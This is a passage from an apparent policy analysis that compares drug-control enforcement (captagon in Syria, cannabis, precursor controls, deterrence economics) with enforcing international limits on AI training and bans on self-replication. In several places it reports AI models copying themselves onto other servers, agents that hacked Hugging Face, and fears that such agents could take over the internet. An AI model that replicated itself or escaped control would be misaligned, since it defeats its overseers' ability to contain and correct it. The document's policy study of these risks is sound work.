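Penalties can influence only the people and companies around a running copy of an AI, because the copy itself cannot pay a fine or go to prison. They should work best against large developers and cloud companies, which have assets to lose and staff who can improve security. The Global Call's organisers envisage national regulators that license advanced systems, audit them and impose severe penalties. AI Safety Connect wants governments to clarify liability and have an independent authority check systems that companies use only internally, since a replication failure might begin there.

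Someone who deliberately releases self-spreading software is harder to deter. Air and colleagues expect criminals and government-linked groups to have reasons to use it, including theft and spying. Many such groups already accept the risk of prosecution for other computer crimes, often because they operate from countries that will not arrest them. A higher maximum sentence would add little deterrence if police could not identify the offender.

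Open-weight models also make it hard to assign responsibility. One company may have trained the model, someone else may have removed its safeguards, and a third party may have connected it to tools and left it unattended. If it then spread to a fourth party's server, prosecutors would have to decide whom to hold responsible. The server's owner would usually be a victim, so punishing owners for every intrusion would be unfair, but a cloud company that ignored repeated warnings would deserve a penalty.

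Heavy penalties could make an escape worse. An employee who notices that a system has copied itself may hesitate to report it if the report could cost the company its licence, and the system might make more copies in the meantime. A law could reduce this risk by punishing concealment more severely than the original failure and giving some protection to companies that report at once.

### A drug that anyone can grow

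Cannabis is the closest drug comparison for a downloadable model because a grower needs no scarce precursor. Seeds, soil, water and lamps all have legal uses. Cuttings from one plant grow into genetically identical plants, so a grower with a good variety does not need to return to the supplier. The methods that worked against methaqualone factories or ephedrine distributors would have had no comparable supplier to target.

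Police can find large cannabis growers, who need space, workers, electricity and customers. A few plants in a spare room are much harder to detect without intrusive searches. Some governments no longer try to prohibit such small-scale growing. Canada has allowed adults in most provinces to grow up to four plants per household since 2018, and Germany has allowed each adult three since 2024. Both still require permits for larger operations, which officials can inspect.

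Authorities could enforce a replication ban in a similar order, beginning with developers, cloud companies and large data centres. That would leave privately owned machines largely unsupervised, as home growers were even when cannabis was illegal. The risk would be greater than with cannabis, because a model can copy itself to another suitable machine within an hour, while a cannabis plant takes months to mature and stays where it is planted.

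For now, a ban may be easier to enforce on AI than on drugs, mainly because few homes have a computer that can run a capable AI agent, whereas almost any home has room for a cannabis plant. But the two smaller Qwen models that replicated in 2026 were already small enough to run on the most powerful consumer graphics cards. As developers fit more ability into models of that size, regulators will be less able to rely on cloud companies and data centres to stop unauthorised copies from running.

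## States that do not enforce: Syrian captagon and an international AI agreement

Licences, inspections and penalties all depend on a government that wants to enforce them. In Syria under Bashar al-Assad, army commanders and relatives of the president made money from captagon, an illegal drug, and no outside body could make them stop. An international limit on AI training would face a similar problem if a powerful state decided to break it.

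### A government in the drug trade

Captagon was once the brand name of fenethylline, a German stimulant that came under international control in 1986. The tablets that dealers now sell under that name mostly contain amphetamine. *Production and Trafficking of Captagon and Methamphetamine Along the Southern Route* (Rose, 2026), an assessment funded by the European Union, traces illicit production from the Balkans to Türkiye, and then to Lebanon and Syria. Production moved each time to a place with weaker enforcement.

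Syria's civil war turned captagon into a major industry. About 80 per cent of captagon seizures since 2019 pointed to Syria as the source, and its factories may have made millions of tablets a day, according to UN News' *Synthetic drug market disrupted in Syria after regime change* (2025). Most of the tablets went to the Arabian Peninsula. The Syrian army's Fourth Armoured Division worked with smugglers and militias to protect the trade.

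Sanctions did not stop captagon production in Syria. The United States tightened its general sanctions on the country under the Caesar Act of 2019. *The Changing Landscape of Drug Trafficking*, a study of Lebanon and Syria, describes how a coordinated official network then protected captagon production because the government was short of money. The war had already ruined the economy, so sanctions were probably only one reason for the shortage. In 2023 the United States, Britain and the EU also sanctioned some of Assad's relatives over captagon, but large-scale production continued.

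Seizures at the border clearly did not create a lasting shortage of captagon. The number of seizures in the region rose steadily between 2020 and 2024. Rose concludes, mainly from these seizures, that the trade grew considerably over the same period, but seizures also rise when police work harder. When Arab governments made action on captagon a condition of restoring normal relations, Assad's government arrested some small smugglers and left the large laboratories alone.

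Export notices could not help much either, because they rely on officials in the importing country to object to suspicious orders. In Syria, those officials worked for a government that was protecting the laboratories.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began closing the factories at once. It wanted relief from sanctions, and its leaders objected to drugs on religious grounds. The Syrian authorities have dismantled 16 laboratories, most of them industrial-scale, and 15 storage sites, according to the latest count by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) in *“Captagon” in the Near and Middle East*. Rose reports that the authorities have seized more than 231 million tablets, almost six times as many as Assad's government seized in its last year.

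In June 2025 the UNODC still described Syria as a major captagon hub, according to UN News (2025). By December the UNODC considered large-scale production disrupted, but warned that old stocks could supply the market for a couple of years. If the factories had been making two million tablets a day, the 231 million seized would equal less than four months of output.

Captagon prices have risen in some Gulf states and in countries bordering Syria, which suggests that the drug is scarcer there. The price data are too poor to show by how much. Of the 11 governments that answered Rose's questionnaire, six had no information on captagon prices.

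Some production has moved out of Syria, and police have found laboratories in Iraq, Egypt, Kuwait, Sudan and Yemen, and as far away as Germany and the Netherlands. But the spread began before Assad fell, partly because his government was trying to look less involved. In Lebanon, authorities raided four laboratories in 2025, which Rose thinks happened mainly because the army could finally enter areas that the armed group Hezbollah had controlled.

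The UNODC also fears that users will switch to methamphetamine, a change that was also already under way. According to its *Methamphetamine supply in Near and Middle East/South-West Asia*, methamphetamine seizures in the wider region have risen since 2022 while amphetamine seizures have fallen.

Syria's captagon industry shrank when a government that wanted to close the laboratories replaced one that profited from them. Outsiders had tried sanctions, seizures and diplomacy for years, but the old government fell to a military offensive that had nothing to do with drug control.

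### What the drug treaties can do to a state

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) can first ask a government to explain itself and correct the problem. If the government does nothing, the INCB can report it to the other treaty members and to UN bodies. Under the 1961 and 1971 conventions, it can, as a last resort, recommend that other countries stop trading the controlled drugs with that state. The 1988 convention, which covers trafficking and precursors, gives it no power to recommend an embargo.

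The INCB criticises governments in its report every year, but it has used the formal procedure against only a limited number of states. It says most of those governments took corrective steps, but outsiders cannot check this because it keeps most of the cases confidential. Afghanistan appears to be the only country it has named as subject to the procedure, which it began there in 2000. Opium poppy cultivation in Afghanistan collapsed briefly under the Taliban's ban, but UN surveys found that it rose overall from about 82,000 hectares in 2000 to 328,000 in 2017.

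The INCB appears never to have recommended an embargo. An embargo on Syria would have done little against captagon because it would have stopped only legal trade. Syrian patients could have lost access to medicines such as phenobarbital, an epilepsy drug covered by the 1971 convention.

Since 1986, the US president has judged each year whether the main drug-producing and transit countries are cooperating on drug control. A country that fails can lose most American aid and American support for development loans, though the president can waive these penalties. Few countries fail, and in 1996 only six did, including Colombia and Syria.

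Colombia failed again in 1997 and restored extradition that December, so the pressure may have helped change its laws. But American estimates of its coca crop doubled between 1995 and 1998, partly because growers were moving there from Peru. Bolivia first failed in 2008, expelled the Drug Enforcement Administration less than two months later, and kept failing for years. Syria had left the list by the time captagon became a major industry. The American law concentrates on drugs that affect the United States, which captagon rarely reached.

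These penalties work best on governments that need American money or care about their reputation. Neither the United States nor China depends on the other's aid, so an AI agreement would need a stronger way to make them comply.

### A draft treaty to halt large training runs

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

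These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would let people keep using existing models but would stop developers from training new ones at that scale, possibly for decades.

Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break the approval rule by reaching 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but it would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ and complete a prohibited run. The cluster limit would do little to stop an existing model from copying itself, since a capable model can run on two H100s.

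A new technical body would track chips from the factory and inspect the monitored sites. At first its inspectors would need continuous physical access, because chip owners could probably defeat today's remote monitoring. The United States and China would also run their own checks through their intelligence agencies and receive everything the technical body learned. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

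The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it necessary. They cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Inspectors would interview researchers and track changes in their employment, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

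A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the coalition called for a challenge inspection, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But an inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, so the procedure would be weakest against the two most important states.

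Confirmed breaches could lead to closer monitoring, surrender of chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. This goes far beyond a recommended drug embargo, and a government could start a military operation based on its own intelligence reports.

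### Inspections in exchange for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder system modelled on the governance of nuclear energy. It would permit large training runs under supervision. National regulators would assess the runs, and an International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries follow them. The agency would rely at first on published documents and remote monitoring, and later on audits of the largest data centres. It would also help member states share in the benefits of AI.

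A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries that failed the agency's checks from importing large numbers of advanced chips until they complied. Companies would report each transfer to a chip registry, and auditors would check a random sample. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

This penalty is more credible than an air strike because exporting countries could apply it without using force. They could also reverse it. It resembles the drug-treaty embargo in form, but advanced chips are essential to the activity the agency wants to control, whereas Syria's captagon makers did not need legal medicines.

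Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they quickly become outdated. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep a country from competing with the leading developers, but it is much weaker for a fixed training limit, because old chips can still perform a prohibited run. Belfield also relied on 2024 assessments that smuggling was fairly small, which is hard to accept given Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute.

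A group of American allies could use Belfield's system to supervise one another and countries that buy their chips, but China, the second most important AI power, would probably stay outside it.

### Secret training and withdrawal

Under either plan, a major power could train in secret or withdraw. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a month and draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, which a government could easily hide at a military base. Inspectors are therefore unlikely to find every breach of the draft treaty's limit.

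Supporters can reply that a breach of that size would achieve little, since existing models were trained with more compute. To gain a real advantage, the cheating state would need a much larger run or much better methods. The largest runs need about as much power as a big city, and foreign intelligence agencies can see the data centres that host them. This reply is convincing for the first years of a treaty. It becomes weaker if secret research makes small runs more productive, and a small research team is much harder to find than a data centre.

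Inspectors would also have to know what the visible data centres were doing. A state that expelled them could immediately start training on chips it had been using legally. Destroying the chips would be safer, because rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues accept the risk so that people can keep using current AI. They also mention a compromise in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently switch off the other's chips, but the technology for that is immature and neither military would welcome it.

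The draft agreement requires a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and, during that year, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat of force is credible mainly against weaker states.

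The two leading powers' best reason to comply would be fear of what cheating could lead to. Assad's government could sell captagon abroad and leave other countries to deal with most of the harm. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a government that built it would be in danger too. Each government would also know that its own cheating might push the other to resume training.

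But this works only if both governments believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. A leader who doubts the danger will see large military and economic gains from continuing. Fear can also undermine an agreement, since a government that suspects its rival of cheating may decide to race rather than wait for proof.

Control of the chip supply is the remaining safeguard. It would work well against most countries, which cannot make advanced chips, but China can already make some, though it lacks the best lithography machines. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient methods and smuggling have made chip controls unreliable, and recommends combining training thresholds with checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. It also criticises Washington for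 loosening controls on some chips while Congress tries to tighten them. Other governments would be reluctant to rely on a chip agreement if its terms could change with each American administration.

### US–China talks in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, produced no signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By late September the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When the presidents met at the White House that month, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*).

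At that summit, the two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

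On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China.

The reported outcomes include no inspections, penalties or limits on training, but the incident channel could be useful sooner than any treaty. If a model began copying itself onto servers in both countries, officials would need to warn each other within hours, and they could agree to do that without letting inspectors into their data centres.

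## How much evasion each ban can tolerate

Drug controls can save lives even when part of the supply gets through. A ban on unlicensed training or self-replication may tolerate much less evasion, because one model or one escaped copy might cause most of the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

### The cases compared

In the table, recovery also covers buyers finding a way around the control.

| Case | Suppliers at the controlled point | Legal uses | Substitutes | Effect | Recovery | Government cooperation |
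|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone, US, 1980s | A few foreign factories | Few | Other sedatives | Drug almost vanished | Never on the former scale | Yes |
| Ephedrine, US, 1995 | Two distributors, perhaps over half of supply | Cold remedies | Cold tablets | Price tripled | 4 months for price, up to 18 for purity and harm | Yes |
| Heroin, Australia, 2001 | Six main importers | Almost none | Other drugs, smaller importers | Opioid deaths fell 65% | Over three years | Yes |
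| MDMA precursors, Europe, 2008 | Few | Almost none | Designer precursors | Most ecstasy tablets had no MDMA | Two to three years | Yes |
| OxyContin, US, 2010 | One manufacturer | Pain relief | Heroin, generic opioids | Misuse of the brand fell, total overdose deaths did not | Users began switching within months | Not needed |
| Fentanyl precursors, 2023 | Many Chinese firms | Very wide | Unlisted chemicals | US deaths fell by a third, cause disputed | Only in the West so far | Partial |
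| AI chips for China, since 2022 | One dominant designer, many resellers | Very wide | Chinese or rented chips | Compute probably well below demand | Smuggled compute tripled in 2025 | China no, transit states partly |
| EUV machines for China | One manufacturer | Chipmaking | Older machines | None sold | Early 2030s at the earliest | Netherlands yes, China no |

Having few suppliers made a sudden shortage possible, but how long it lasted depended more on the available substitutes. This was true even when a single manufacturer changed the product, as with OxyContin, or when governments cooperated, as they did against MDMA precursors. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, particularly because researchers are more likely to study a dramatic shortage than a control that had no effect.

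A wider review, *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010), likewise finds that prices usually recover from a disruption within a year or two. The American cocaine shortage of 1989–90 lasted about 18 months and raised prices by 50 to 100 per cent at its peak. The review also cites a credible account of LSD becoming scarce around 2001 after a few important producers were imprisoned, which is more encouraging for enforcement in small markets.

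### Enforcement as a tax

In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug dealers treat the risk of punishment as a business cost. Dealers expect extra money for risking prison, just as miners earn more than people who do similar work in safer places. Dealers pass this cost on to customers, so enforcement works "almost like a tax", as Caulkins and Reuter put it.

Suppose police seize a third of all shipments. Traffickers then send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they want to deliver, and raise the price to cover the loss. Dealers also charge more to cover the risk of prison. If a dealer would accept a prison sentence only for $500,000, and has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it, he needs an extra $250,000 to stay in business. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 per cent of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, compensation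 for physical danger 33 per cent, and the wholesale price in Colombia 1 per cent.

The risk of prison adds less to the price of each unit when a seller moves large quantities. In one example, a smuggler handles 500 kilograms of cocaine a year and a street dealer half a kilogram. Even if the smuggler wants 100 times as much compensation for the risk, he spreads it over 1,000 times as much cocaine, so it adds only a tenth as much to the price of each gram. This may help explain why smuggled AI chips carry a fairly low premium. A smuggler who wanted $20 million for the risk of prison would add only 4 per cent to the price of a $500 million order.

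Tougher enforcement does not always make drugs more expensive. An American cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. The market had grown, smuggling routes had changed and dealing had probably become less violent. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, conclude that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but find little evidence that extra arrests, prison terms or seizures raise them further.

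Like a tax, a smuggling premium deters the buyers least willing to pay. Enough chips to reach the EU training threshold in a month cost roughly $175 million at legal prices and would cost about $260 million to $350 million at the usual smuggling premium. A start-up might give up at that price, but a government or a large company probably would not, and they are the buyers most able to train a dangerous model.

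Enforcement may achieve more before a market has formed. If drug sales grow tenfold while police resources grow fivefold, the risk per kilogram sold halves. Caulkins and Reuter therefore think it is easier to keep a small market small than to shrink a large one, though they admit that researchers can rarely measure a market that never appeared. An AI regulator that acted early could concentrate its staff on a few offenders instead of spreading them across hundreds of unlicensed developers.

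### What deters a smuggler, a company and a state

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better by offending than by spending their time on something else. In its simplest form, a person offends if

gain > probability of punishment × penalty

A government can make offending less attractive by raising either the probability of punishment or the penalty. Becker notes a common view among people with judicial experience that raising the probability deters more.

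A chip smuggler might make $50 million, about what one trader in an earlier case made. If the chance of punishment were 25 per cent, the penalty would have to feel worse than losing $200 million to deter him. Few smugglers could pay such a fine, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of prison. But if he lives in a country that will not arrest him, the chance of punishment is close to zero, and no penalty can deter him.

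A large AI company has a known address and thousands of employees, so the probability of punishment could be high. But the penalties are weak, because fines like those in the FRONTIER Act are small compared with the value of a large training run. Prison would deter executives more than fines because they could not pass it on to shareholders, and an order to shut down the model would take away what the company gained from the violation.

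No court can imprison a state, so other states have to impose the penalty for cheating on an international agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If one starts a secret project and the other finds out in time, the other resumes development too, and the cheater loses the benefits of the pause. Both countries have reason to keep the agreement as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

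That monitoring becomes more expensive over time because chips keep accumulating during the pause, and a secret project could use them to catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months to reach the paused frontier if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later. Cooperation stops being worthwhile for at least one side after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not hold even at the start. These dates are only illustrations because the payoffs are assumed, but the result suggests that a treaty should limit the number of new chips as well as their use.

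### When one success is enough

Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, since catching every offender would cost more than it was worth. This is a reasonable way to think about drugs. If overdoses are roughly proportional to the fentanyl supply, halving the supply saves about half the lives at risk, which the police can count as a success.

Stopping most violations is not enough if a single one could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten organisations try to train a prohibited model, and the authorities have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Halving the number of attempts would reduce that only to 41 per cent. To reduce it to 10 per cent with ten attempts, the authorities would need about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one.

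The number of attempts matters as much as the quality of enforcement. If only three organisations could afford the run, the same 90 per cent chance of stopping each would leave a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Self-replication is likely to involve many more attempts, because anyone with a downloaded model and suitable hardware can try. If there were 1,000 attempts and the authorities had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape.

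These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which they probably would not be. If all ten developers relied on the same gap in the rules, they might all succeed or all fail. The chance of any success would then be only 10 per cent, but success would produce ten prohibited models at once. Evaders may also learn from one another's failures, which would raise the risk above 65 per cent, while an arrest that exposed a shared supplier would lower it.

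A ban can tolerate much more evasion if harm grows in proportion to the amount of evasion. On average one of the ten attempts would succeed, so if every success did the same limited damage, enforcement would prevent 90 per cent of the damage. This may describe fraud by AI agents, where twice as many copies can cheat roughly twice as many people. It also fits the chip export controls, because the United States can keep its lead over China even if many chips get through.

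Nobody knows how much harm the most capable models could do by copying themselves. A copy that a cloud company deletes within a day may do little. But in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like those that hacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, a replication ban could soon need to prevent almost all evasion.

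### What a year or two could buy

A ban that eventually fails may still do lasting good. Most people who use a drug start within a narrow range of ages, so a shortage during those years can keep some people from ever starting. For AI, the lasting benefit would have to come from how researchers and governments used the delay.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could not have studied those problems in them. He believes current models are much more useful for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to learn how to make models follow their developers' intentions and how to test whether they do. He also wants outside evaluators inside AI companies to check the companies' work, and more time for the public to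 debate how to use the technology.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a scenario in which AI development would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling but can allow only 12 months of delay, because a rival would catch up in about a year. Without protection, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk. If safety research went as well as assumed, a developer would need at least 17 months of work with all its computers to meet the ceiling. If the research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

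One plan in the scenario reduces the risk of catastrophe to 8 per cent. The developer works only on safety for 12 months, then does the development it would otherwise have done. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the computers this frees for more safety work. The 8 per cent is not a prediction, because it depends on the 75 per cent figure, which is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan also relies on the same growth in computing power that makes an international pause harder to police.

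Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. He wants an immediate pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei has proposed a milder measure, in which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland's group expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. It estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days if other research continued.

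If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would also mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing diseases and reversing ageing. On those figures, launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent. If safety research reduces the risk over time, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

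This conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom also counts only people alive today, and accepts that extinction would matter much more to someone who included future generations. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for faster development "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. But even Bostrom's figures allow a wait of several years when the risk is high and safety research is making steady progress. They give little support to a ban that continues after the research has stalled.

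### The cost of near-total enforcement

Stopping 99 per cent of violations would require far more intrusive policing than stopping half. Caulkins and Reuter give two examples of governments that drastically reduced an established drug trade: Communist China suppressed opium in the 1950s, and a group in Myanmar reduced opium production between 1998 and 2007. Both used coercion that was "not compatible with even a modest level of civil rights", and Caulkins and Reuter knew of no democracy that had achieved such a reduction.

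Less effective enforcement has also done harm. Caulkins and Reuter thought the United States could release half of the about 500,000 drug prisoners it held when they wrote without a large increase in drug use. Holland and colleagues report that drug offences in Britain have led to more than three million criminal records since 1971. Black people there are nearly nine times as likely as white people to be stopped and searched for drugs.

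An AI ban could start with far fewer suspects than a drug ban, since only large companies and governments can do the biggest training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, focuses on finding AI computers, checking that known ones are not being used for large training runs, and confirming the results of model tests. Inspectors could do much of this without watching ordinary users. However, the proposals assume strong political support, and they would not stop people from discovering better training methods.

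*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how to enforce limits on research itself. To find forbidden research, inspectors would need to know what scientists were studying and discussing. A mathematician could come under suspicion for an idea with many harmless uses.

Critics of strict controls also fear that the controlling authority might abuse its power. AI chips are useful throughout the economy, so officials who decided who could have them could favour their allies and weaken their opponents. The comparison with nuclear energy is only partly reassuring, because inspectors can guard uranium without monitoring electricity users, whereas an AI chip's owner can switch it from medical research to a prohibited task. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, so the authorities would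 have no fixed date for giving up their powers.

Supporters reply that these dangers are smaller than the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and adopt the full restrictions in stages, which would give governments time to add courts and other safeguards. Their draft would also leave small clusters unmonitored. If the chance of catastrophe is near 75 per cent, inspecting data centres and some researchers is a small burden by comparison. The case for inspections is much weaker at 1 per cent, particularly if the authority could become permanent.

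The ban would also become harder to enforce if training kept getting cheaper at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Within a few years, inspectors would have to monitor the computers of small companies and university departments, or prevent the research that makes training cheaper.
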